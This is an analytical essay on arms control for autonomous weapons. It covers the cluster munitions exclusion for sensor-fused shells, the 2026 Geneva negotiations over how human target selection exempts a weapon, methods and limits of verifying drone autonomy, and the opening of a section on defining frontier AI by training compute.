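Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, meet all five conditions. Each shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they descend and scan the ground with sensors. If a submunition detects an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself. Germany, Switzerland and Australia had bought SMArt 155, while France and Sweden had BONUS. All of these countries joined the Convention and could keep their shells.

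The American CBU-105 bomb works on the same principle but releases forty submunitions, which is more than the exclusion allows. The United States did not take part in the Dublin conference, where the participating governments adopted a limit that their own weapons met.

There was also a humanitarian case for the exclusion. Its stated aim in Article 2(2)(c) is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", and a low limit on the number of submunitions helps with both. An American M26 rocket carries 644 submunitions, so a failure rate of 5 percent would leave about 32 unexploded. At the same rate, ten SMArt shells would leave about one.

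The draft that went to Dublin left this exclusion blank, and governments that wanted an exclusion had to argue for it. Britain hoped to keep the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct device whose makers claimed a failure rate of about 1 percent. Researchers who surveyed strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated that closer to 10 percent had failed, and Britain gave up the M85 during the conference. It also gave up a helicopter rocket that carried nine bomblets. The rocket met the limit on the number of bomblets, but they were far too light and had no sensors.

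The case for trusting the sensors was weaker. The clause does not require the "single target object" to be military, and a sensor designed to detect large, warm vehicles might select a civilian lorry. It also sets no maximum failure rate. In 2015 Human Rights Watch found unexploded CBU-105 submunitions in Yemen, although these also had self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The exclusion was still a reasonable bargain, because a shell with two submunitions causes a small fraction of the harm that led to the ban, and some of the five governments might otherwise have stayed out of the treaty.

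The cluster munitions ban excludes these shells partly because they can find a target without help. In the Geneva negotiations, that same ability could bring them under the description of an autonomous weapon.

### How paragraph 25(a) divides the work

Paragraph 25 of the Group's 2026 text describes systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Sub-paragraph A begins with an inclusion sentence, which keeps a system within that description even if a person designs, programs or otherwise determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The exclusion sentence that follows, as worded in the June draft, removed a system from the description if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

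Every autonomous weapon needs some instruction about what to attack. Without the inclusion sentence, a government could argue that giving this instruction, for example by loading a library of radar signals into a loitering munition, counts as human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the sentence was also part of a bargain. Norway had not wanted the description to require that a weapon "identify" a target as well as select and engage it. It called accepting this requirement a big concession, which it could make because the inclusion sentence made clear that setting a target's parameters would not take a weapon out of the description.

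*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) traces the exclusion sentence to 5 March 2026, when it applied only if personnel chose "the specific target(s)". By 5 June the Chair had added groups of targets. This brought the sentence close to the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

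The addition of groups matters more than the rest of the sentence. As Sari points out, a missile sent against one preselected target has no other target to choose, so paragraph 25 would not cover it even without an exclusion. But a weapon sent against a group may have to choose which member to hit, and the exclusion can apply even if the weapon makes that choice on its own.

### Pakistan's objection

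Pakistan argued that armed forces determine groups of targets by their characteristics. For example, an officer might order an attack on "the tanks north of the river" without having seen any of them. If those tanks count as a specific group, Pakistan warned, "the second sentence undoes the first, and the characterization captures very little". The first sentence would include a tank-hunting munition in the description because its crew had set only target characteristics, and the second would exclude it because those characteristics defined a group.

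Pakistan's main example was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period, with the munition itself selecting what to strike and when. Pakistan considered this exactly the kind of weapon that had led to the Group's mandate. It preferred the March wording, which did not mention groups. Failing that, it could accept "specific" before both "target" and "group of targets" if the record stated that a group defined solely by characteristics was not a specific group.

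In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had announced only "minor changes, primarily grammatical or technical in nature". At the session, it asked the Group to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets", so that each member of the group would have to be specific. Otherwise, it said, "group" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general, and a weapon that selected the individual tank would fall outside the description. Brazil, Switzerland, Austria and Bangladesh were among those who agreed.

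The Chair rejected the ICRC's word order. He argued that if every member had to be specific, the word "group" would be superfluous, and the text could just refer to a "specific target or targets". Mexico had already proposed that wording, and Austria and Switzerland later supported the idea. The Chair's argument was grammatically correct, but it also showed that the reference to groups was meant to cover groups whose members nobody has picked out individually.

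Israel had the opposite fear. It thought "a set of potential targets" in the inclusion sentence sounded too much like a list of targets a human had already selected, so the description might cover weapons that only carry out a human choice. It asked for "a set of characteristics of potential targets" instead. If an officer picks twenty buildings and lets a weapon strike any five of them, the twenty are both potential targets and a specific group, so each delegation could cite one of the two sentences in support of its view.

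### Munitions that search for hours or days

Brazil accepted that the exclusion was meant for fire-and-forget weapons, which have existed for decades and usually fly for a short time. It was concerned about loitering munitions that an operator directs at a specific target but that then search for hours or days. A lorry that stood alone in a field at launch might be parked beside a school when the munition finds it. The operator would have chosen the target without knowing the conditions in which the weapon would strike. Ireland similarly said that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates.

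Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The Chair put a shorter phrase on the screen that afternoon, and other governments proposed their own versions over the next day:

| Proposed by | What personnel would have to do, besides determining the target |
|---|---|
| Chair | Determine "the moment of engagement" |
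| Britain | Determine the "circumstances of engagement" |
| United States | Determine "the timing of the attack" |
| Singapore | "Take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack" |
| China | Nothing further, though the moment of engagement "may also be taken into account" |

Adding a condition to an exclusion means that fewer weapons are excluded, the opposite of the effect an extra condition had in China's five characteristics. The two effects are easy to confuse, and Nigeria and Belgium both objected to the additional words, arguing that they might exclude more autonomous weapons.

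Türkiye understood this effect and opposed the addition because of it. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate called the exclusion "dear to our heart" and had insisted that morning that the Group preserve it in full. She said that with a condition on timing, loitering munitions and fire-and-forget systems would not qualify for the exclusion whenever a human designated the target but the system chose when to fire. Türkiye makes such weapons, including the Kargu-2, which became widely known after a United Nations panel reported its use in Libya in 2020 and described a "fire, forget and find" capability.

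Singapore, India and Britain objected that nobody who launches a missile or torpedo at a moving ship can fix the exact moment of impact. China said the same of trigger-activated weapons, which armies have used since the First World War. Britain's term "circumstances" avoided this problem, but Singapore replied that an operator can only anticipate the weather or an enemy's actions, not determine them. Israel thought any such condition was irrelevant because a human makes the critical judgment by choosing the target.

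Brazil rejected Singapore's version the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the change would let states exclude weapons just because someone had determined a specific target, even if the operators did not know the circumstances of the attack. Brazil was right about the difference between the verbs, because a staff officer could truthfully claim to have taken the expected circumstances into account before almost any launch, including one that left a munition searching for three days.

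Türkiye and Brazil may both have overestimated how much the extra words would affect weapons sent after a single target. A weapon that does not qualify for the exclusion is autonomous only if it also identifies, selects and engages a target by itself. If a crew chooses a ship and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile does not select a target, even if the crew did not know when it would hit. The same may be true of Brazil's munition if it looks for only one lorry, however long that takes. The condition on time would make a clearer difference to a weapon sent against a group of targets, because the weapon may choose among them hours after launch.

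### Missiles and air defences

China asked the Group to delete the inclusion sentence, saying it was vague and might cover weapons that involve human intervention, such as missiles. The Chair strongly cautioned against removing either sentence because doing so would "tear apart the text".

China's concern was reasonable if one read the inclusion sentence alone, since engineers program a missile's seeker to recognize certain targets. But the exclusion sentence already exempts a missile whose crew has chosen the target, so missiles were a poor reason to delete the inclusion sentence. Deleting it would mainly have helped exempt weapons that search for a type of target, because a government could then have argued that programming the type was human intervention.

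Czechia's concern about air defences and vehicle protection systems was harder to resolve. A tank crew may have a fraction of a second to react to a rocket, so nobody can select the rocket as a target before the defence fires. Czechia asked the Group to distinguish between people who set criteria and people who determine a specific target, but that distinction counts against the systems it wanted to protect. A ship's crew that switches on an automatic gun has set criteria for incoming objects but has not determined a specific target.

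Britain had offered an alternative to an exclusion clause in 2018. According to Sari, it suggested that a gun like the Phalanx detects targets within limits set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. On that view, the gun falls outside the definition and needs no exclusion. But a radar-hunting munition also only matches what it detects against limits that people have set, so the same argument would put it outside the definition too.

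The Convention on Cluster Munitions dealt with air defence more directly by excluding any munition "designed exclusively for an air defence role". A similar clause for autonomous weapons would exempt the ship's gun but not munitions that search for vehicles or people. Sub-paragraph C leaves room for such a clause in later negotiations, and Italy suggested postponing any exclusion of specific weapon systems until then. Norway saw little need for an exclusion. It thought covering close-in defences such as the ship's gun would cause no problem, because they raise no particular concerns about human control. That is a good argument if the later rules allow such guns to operate normally, but a navy can't be sure they will until it has seen them.

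### The Chair's answer on groups

According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded on 4 September the Group's understanding that "specific group of targets" refers to a grouping that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people set only a category or class, and the system decides which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the inclusion sentence applies and the system stays within the description.

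This gave Pakistan most of what it had asked for. The exclusion applies when an order identifies a formation, such as the tank column that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed, even though the weapon may decide which tank to hit. It does not apply when the order sets a category, such as any tank in a district.

The Chair's answer did not cover how large a formation could be, how far apart its members could be, or what happens if it breaks up before the weapon arrives. A platoon of four tanks on a road is an easy case. An armoured division spread over fifty kilometres is also a formation that personnel can identify, but a weapon released against it would have much the same choice of targets as one released against tanks in general.

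Three days earlier, Norway had read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only a single target, such as a vehicle with a particular licence plate, or a single group whose members were together in space and time, such as a convoy on a certain road. If an operator named enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, Norway understood that the system would still fall within the description. This is odd because the operator has chosen each of the three combatants individually but may not have looked at each vehicle in the convoy. The Chair's explanation does not require a group's members to be close together, so a government could argue that A, B and C are also a group.

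The Chair recorded no understanding on timing. He had put the text on a screen without reading it aloud, so the transcript does not show which, if any, of the phrases about the moment, timing or circumstances of an attack remained in the exclusion. On 31 August, Pakistan had offered to drop its request to move the word "specific" if the Chair confirmed that personnel would have to determine both the target and the moment of engagement. His statement on groups met Pakistan's original concern but did not give that confirmation.

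### The test systems under both sentences

The table shows how the two sentences apply to each test system in two attacks. It follows the Chair's explanation of groups and assumes no condition on time.

| System | Outside the description when | Within the description when |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | An officer assigns it one incoming missile | The crew leaves it to fire at whatever meets its settings |
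| Fire-and-forget missile | The pilot picks the target before launch | The pilot fires it into an area to find any ship of a certain type |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | The crew sends it against one known radar | It searches a district for any radar in its library |
| Border sentry gun | An operator approves each target | It fires alone at anyone who enters a zone |
| Target-recommending software | A person approves each target | It sends its own choices straight to armed drones |
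| Updated drone | Its pilot marks a particular column of tanks | It looks for any tank in a district |

The missile in the right-hand column has to be able to search for and choose a target, which many fire-and-forget missiles cannot do. Sari notes that a homing missile begins to resemble a loitering munition once its operator lets it accept any target of a given class within a search area.

The capability wording covers the sentry gun whatever its setting, but the exclusion sentence exempts it for each attack in which an operator chooses the target. A state with such guns on its border could therefore truthfully say that none of its attacks had involved an autonomous weapon, as long as it did not change the setting.

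Whether the exclusion covers the software depends on how strictly one reads the phrase "have themselves determined". If the software produces a list of 200 targets and an officer approves it in one click, the officer has authorized the attack, but it is doubtful that the officer determined the group of targets.

### One munition in two attacks

Whether a SMArt shell falls within the description can depend on how it is used. Suppose an artillery battery fires one at a company of tanks that a drone has filmed crossing a bridge. The shell falls outside the description because personnel have identified a particular formation. The next day, the battery fires an identical shell over a wood where tanks might be hiding. Nobody has identified a formation, and the submunitions scan for anything that matches their settings. This shell falls within the description, provided that scanning for a vehicle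 and firing at it counts as selecting a target.

A shell that falls outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions' ban stays outside it regardless of use, because its status depends on its design. Paragraph 25 begins with a definition based on capability, but its exclusion makes a weapon's status depend partly on use. Unlike the Convention's limit of ten submunitions, the exclusion therefore protects no particular country's arsenal. Any state can take a weapon outside the definition for one attack by having its officers choose the target, as many supporters of regulation want them to do.

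The exclusion works well for rules about attacks. A limit on how long a weapon may search is most useful when the weapon, rather than a person, selects the target. The exclusion fits less well with duties that apply before there is an attack or anyone has chosen a target. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) required states to take its prohibitions and requirements into account in design and development as well as use, and recommended legal reviews while a weapon was still under study.

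One solution would be to treat a weapon as covered during development if it can hunt by category, and to apply the exclusion only to individual attacks. The Chair's statement that capability is what matters supports this reading. The test in the Pentagon's directive is instead whether a weapon "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A state that used this test could buy a drone able to hunt for any tank, declare that its officers would always choose the targets, and treat the drone as outside the description from the start.

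## What an inspector could check under each kind of definition

A government that promises its officers will always choose a drone's targets is asking other governments to trust it. Whether they could verify its compliance depends partly on how the treaty defines the weapon, because each kind of definition calls for different evidence.

### Hardware, files and attack records

Under a capability-based definition, an inspector has to establish what a weapon can do. Sometimes the hardware is enough to show this. A loitering munition with a radar seeker, a library of signals and no radio link to its crew can plainly find a radar by itself. A small drone with a camera, a processor and a radio is harder to judge, because it could use the same parts whether a pilot or a program controls it. The inspector would have to examine the software, or release the drone over a test range with dummy tanks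 and watch whether it searches for them. If it doesn't, the test hasn't proved that it can't, because the owner chooses which program to load that day.

Under a design-based definition, the inspector would mainly read documents, such as the army's list of requirements, the contract, the test plans and the crew's manuals. A contract that pays a company for automatic target search is strong evidence, but finding no such contract is weak evidence because the owner keeps the files and can write them with inspectors in mind. Other governments may learn of a secret programme only by luck. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts how Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

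Under a use-based definition, inspectors would check a record of each attack showing who picked the target, when, and what the operator could see. An army could keep a thousand drones with a searching mode and still comply if it never used that mode. Inspectors would have nothing to check in peacetime, because the records would exist only after an attack, which might already have killed people.

### The same drone with different software

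The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They could not detect a drone's searching mode this way, because the drone emits nothing that reveals it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that checks like the neutron test rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI systems have no equivalent.

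The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote the working paper *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favour a ban. They warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option.

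Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that even if an army let inspectors read its control program and they found no violation, the army could upload a modified version soon afterwards. He also expected armed forces to reject such inspections as much too intrusive. Inspectors who read the code would learn which features it uses to recognize tanks, and an enemy who knew those features could disguise its tanks.

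Autonomy is easier to spot during development and testing. Gubrud and Altmann argued that a militarily potent autonomous weapon needs a great deal of both while it operates by itself, and that a state would struggle to conceal this on a large scale. The argument is weaker for a state that can do much of its testing in simulation or in a war it is already fighting.

### Fifty drones out of four hundred

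Suppose an army has 400 identical drones and has secretly given 20 of them a searching mode. Inspectors pick 50 at random. The chance that they miss all 20 is

350/400 × 349/399 × … × 331/381 ≈ 0.065

Each of the twenty fractions is the chance that one more searching drone is among those left in the hangar. So the inspectors have about a 94 percent chance of picking at least one searching drone.

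An inspector can pick a drone to examine and still not find out what it can do. The table shows how this possibility changes the odds.

| What the inspectors face | Chance of finding at least one searching drone |
|---|---|
| Every examination of a searching drone reveals the mode | 94 percent |
| Each examination has a separate 30 percent chance of revealing it | 54 percent |
| All 20 drones hide the mode in the same way, and that method has a 70 percent chance of defeating every examination | 28 percent |
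| The army loads the mode after the inspectors leave | 0 |

In the second case, the inspectors could get back to 94 percent by examining about 170 drones instead of 50. In the third case, a larger sample would hardly help, because anything they missed on one drone they would also miss on the others. The third case is more realistic for software, since an army would normally install the same hidden program on all 20.

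The last case is worse because even an accurate inspection report would be useless. An army that keeps the program on a server can pass every inspection, then convert all 400 drones on the first night of a war. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor every upload, which would require permanent access to the army's networks.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Access on that scale would solve most of the problem, and Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states almost never grant it. They assume that a state can choose to make its compliance visible by opening its territory, but that any access it gives will also reveal other things, such as a badly defended base, that a rival could exploit in a war.

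In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. During each period a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. The first state will keep to a deal without inspections when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is how much more value the deal creates than the two sides would have if it collapsed, so it is also the most the other state could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be if it armed successfully than if it were caught. The cost of arming for one period is k, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what a cheater risks losing, and it includes λ because new weapons become known once they exist. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

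Monitoring has to be closer when a secret weapon is worth more. In an invented example that ignores k and δ, λ is 0.1 and S is 10. The deal then holds as long as the other state detects cheating at least 22 percent of the time if G is 30, or at least 56 percent of the time if G is 60.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. When spies and satellites cannot meet it, the first state has to let inspectors in. A second condition, the security requirement, then sets a maximum on openness. The inspectors' government must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the model implies that some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

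The paper tests the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and anyone could see them under construction. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, because France insisted on inspections and Britain resisted them. Inspections would have exposed how few weapons Britain had, which its First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded him. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

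The trade-off eased during the INF Treaty negotiations. In the 1980 to 1983 talks, the United States asked for "anytime anywhere" inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. In the second round, American negotiators proposed access to a single missile factory and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the others. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

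This is good evidence that the trade-off matters, but weaker evidence that it decides most cases. In the model, both sides know how much inspections would endanger the state that admits them, but American officials were largely unaware of how seriously Saddam took this danger in Iraq. They read his obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, so misunderstanding caused some of the damage that the theory attributes to the trade-off. Domestic politics is a rival explanation. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because neither side will accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy the hawks. But Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in it that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

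The theory also assumes that enough access would make detection certain. That was plausible for Iraq, where inspectors could in principle have watched every suspicious building. But a download can change a drone's mode, and to detect that, inspectors would in effect have to watch the whole army.

### Why drones are a bad case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why the trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. They rated 24 kinds of military technology on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, based on the technology's physical traits, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly an owner could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they see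 more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

Long-range missiles became easier to control once the two superpowers moved them into silos, which distinguished them from space rockets on open launch pads. By the 1970s the United States had stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Weapons that attack satellites were harder to control. In the 1978 talks on these weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as one, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds.

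Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Five technologies fit this description: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only new agreement on any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join this group, because any sign of its purpose would be deep in its source code.

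Five cases are not many, and each agreement that failed had political opponents as well as technical problems. Vaynman and Volpe accept this and claim only that technology has a separate effect when other things are equal. Their measure also fits autonomous weapons imperfectly, because it concerns the distinction between military and civilian uses, whereas an inspector of armed drones has to tell one military version from another. That is probably harder than telling a military drone from a civilian one, which has no bomb rack.

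They recommend a use-based definition, advising governments to regulate behaviour when they cannot verify capabilities. They admit the drawback that a state can respond only after the damage is done. The GGE on LAWS instead used capability wording, which is the hardest of the three kinds for inspectors to check. The 2026 exclusion depends on who determined the target, so attack records would be the natural evidence.

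### Tamper-evident attack records

Gubrud and Altmann designed a system of such records in 2013, and Altmann updated it in 2024. It would apply to every remotely operated weapon, and works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
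2. A program runs the record through a hash function, which produces a short code. Changing a single bit of the record would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are public, stores the code with the time of the order to attack.
4. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot.
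5. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the codes from time to time. Months later, they can ask for the full record of a particular attack and check that it still produces the same code.

A weapon that destroys itself when it strikes would send its data to the control station before the attack. The organization could choose attacks to check at random or follow up suspicions. Altmann mentions two warning signs: a reaction too fast for a human and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

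The scheme largely avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the inspectors receive codes that are meaningless to a spy, and the state hands over video only when it no longer matters to the fighting. The scheme also adds little burden, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

A matching code proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but not that the record was true in the first place. An army could film a soldier at a console, pressing buttons that did nothing, while the drone's software chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and suggest physical keys that operators and commanders must carry. An army could easily stage one attack, but staging thousands would require many soldiers to keep the secret.

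Unregistered weapons are a bigger gap. If an army attacks with unregistered drones, investigators have no codes to collect and have to work from wreckage and witnesses. A state could then deny that the drones were its own.

Jamming would make a rule requiring human control of every attack hard to follow even for an army that intended to comply. The code on the weapon is supposed to show that the weapon was in contact with its operator, but an enemy can break that contact by jamming the radio. The drone would then have to abandon its attack. Armies want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep working despite jamming, so this is when the rule would hamper them most and when they would be most tempted to break it.

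The system also does not match the treaty its inventors proposed, which would forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile weapons "capable of autonomous target selection and engagement". That is a capability-based ban, and attack records can show only how a state uses its weapons. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on routine inspections and national intelligence to detect the other violations, and they expect intelligence to reveal any secret programme large enough to be a strategic threat. That may be right about a large new weapon, but it is doubtful for software that an army could copy onto drones it already owns.

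No army has adopted the scheme. Altmann says the glass boxes still need development and testing, and that researchers have not yet systematically studied how states might cheat. He suggests starting without a treaty, by having a trusted intermediary keep the codes so that it can confirm that a recording is authentic.

### Visible features, demonstrations and newer proposals

A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be far easier to check. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and the attachment points for weapons under a wing, which can't be added through a software update. Altmann thinks this ban would be the best solution but is no longer available, because around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up. It would also forbid many weapons under human control, so it poorly suits a treaty about autonomy.

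He proposes a more modest exchange of information, modelled on European agreements from the end of the Cold War. Under those agreements, states shared photographs of their tanks, along with the tanks' weight and the calibre of their guns. For drones, he would add size. Inspectors could use this information to help count weapons and notice new types, but not to determine which mode a drone was in.

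Altmann also wants states to let inspectors watch military exercises. An exercise could show that a drone responds when its operator calls it back, or that a unit has enough operators for its drones. But as with a test on a range, the army would choose what the inspectors saw. Exercises are more useful for what the army reveals by mistake. For example, inspectors would have reason to ask questions if a unit with ten operators routinely launched 200 armed drones.

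*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers placing inspectors in military production facilities to check that nobody is building especially powerful new weapons. It rates this as feasible within two to four years but lists political will and loss of privacy as large obstacles. It also says inspectors may struggle to look for weapons nobody has imagined yet. A factory inspector would also miss a searching mode that the army installs after delivery.

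Cryptography might one day let a weapon's owner prove which program ran without revealing the program. Such proofs currently take too much computing to be practical for large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which a proof took 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters, and puts the extra computing at roughly 500,000 times the normal amount. Software that recognizes a tank can be much smaller, so a proof for a drone might take less computing. But proving that the approved program ran at one time would not show what ran at other times, or whether the drone held other programs.

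Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better tools will solve the problem. The analysis that detects a violation can also reveal sensitive information in data that looked harmless, and a state has to worry about what a rival's future systems might extract from data it hands over today. States therefore have reason to be cautious about sharing even the times and serial numbers in attack records. Even without video, a list of every engagement would show how often an army's drones attack and which units are busiest.

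Daley wants inspected states to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this property "filterability" and says nobody has yet shown that it would hold for a whole agreement against a hostile state. The glass box comes closer to filterability than most ideas, because it separates the code that proves compliance from the video that contains the secrets.

### Rules that work without inspectors

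Gubrud and Altmann argue that states regularly respect several bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on bullets that expand in the body, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. They are replying to an objection that critics of an autonomous weapons treaty can raise, that a rule nobody can verify is worthless, or worse, because honest states will follow it and dishonest ones will not.

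The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample. It has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it notoriously violated. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years.

Coe and Vaynman's inequality helps explain the difference. An army gains very little from bullets that make worse wounds, so G is small and even poor monitoring is enough. Surgeons would also notice the wounds. A secret stock of biological weapons could be far more valuable, and a state can hide production inside an ordinary vaccine plant.

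Autonomous weapons fall at different points between these cases. A gun that picks out people in a crowd offers a modest advantage over one with an operator, and survivors and journalists may be able to report what it did. A swarm that hunts an enemy's missile launchers might decide a war in its first hours. Gubrud and Altmann similarly consider their package of records, inspections and investigations sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at targets without strategic importance, but expect strategic weapons to need stronger measures. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could therefore be worth having even with weak verification, but a ban on swarms that hunt missile launchers probably would not last if states had to trust each other to comply.

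Honest states would still bear more of the burden, because a country with a free press and independent courts will find it harder to keep an illegal drone programme secret than a closed country will. Gubrud and Altmann would make it a legal duty for soldiers and citizens to report violations, but that duty would be more effective in Norway than in North Korea. This imbalance is a serious argument for verification but a weaker one against having any rule, since democracies already follow laws of war that some of their enemies ignore.

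Verification does not have to catch everything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that an early inspection system for civilian nuclear programmes concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, none of the secret weapons programmes involved produced a bomb before other means exposed it or the state abandoned it. That record is reassuring about slow programmes with large buildings, but software leaves much less time for detection.

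Detecting a violation is also no use if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American defence institute sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is true, it counts equally against all treaties, however good their inspections.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some applications if everyone is clear about which uses the ban covers and can verify that others comply. They consider military software difficult to verify, but think several methods could work.

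### Who gains from an impractical demand

A state that dislikes a treaty can block it without openly opposing it, by asking for inspections that no other state would accept. If the talks then fail over verification, the state keeps its weapons, and the states that refused inspection appear to be hiding something.

The American demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" in the early 1980s had some of these features. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. It is less clear whether they knew this when they made the demand. The United States later settled for much less and signed the treaty, which suggests at least some of the people involved wanted an agreement.

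The main dispute in the 1963 test ban talks was over how many on-site inspections to allow, since instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable, and that neither came from a seismologist. Other differences also remained, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed inspections.

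Opponents of a full test ban also used a real technical problem. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew exactly how practical this was, so opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects the same in disputes about AI, where some objections will expose real faults and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

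Altmann says that governments have sometimes used supposed unverifiability as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control. The later history of the test ban gives this some support. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The National Academies then studied the technical questions at the government's request and published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. If verification had been the only obstacle, a decade of technical work would probably have made more difference.

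A demand for strict inspections can also be sincere. France wanted them in the 1920s and 1930s because it feared German rearmament, and it had seen intrusive supervision work in Germany after the First World War. A state that plans to cheat has reason to call inspections impractical, so a government that resists verification may deserve more suspicion than one that asks for it.

A few signs help to tell a pretext from a real concern. A sincere government would accept on its own bases what it asks of others, fund research into methods that might meet its objection, and reduce its demand when offered a workable substitute. The American National Security Commission on AI passed part of this test by recommending a search for technical means to verify future agreements, even though it called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

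In 2024 Altmann found it striking that verification had played little part in the debate on autonomous weapons, though there was then no treaty to verify. The CCW's parties agreed in November 2026 to draw up an instrument, but it has "no clear content", as Løvold put it, so the argument over verification is still to come. A government that wanted to block the instrument could accept the broad capability wording and then insist on proof, which nobody knows how to supply, that no party's drones contain a searching mode.

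## Defining frontier AI by training compute, capability or use

A frontier AI model is software, like a drone's searching mode, but training one takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Many proposals to restrict frontier AI therefore define it by the computation used in training, which outsiders have some chance of checking. Others define it by what a model can do or what people may use it for.

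As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights does not limit how powerful a model may be. The closest working example is a law, the European Union's AI Act, whose numerical threshold applies to any company offering a model in the EU. The international proposals are open letters and researchers' drafts, so no government has yet had to defend their wording in a negotiation.

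### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. This gives a simple estimate:

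training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

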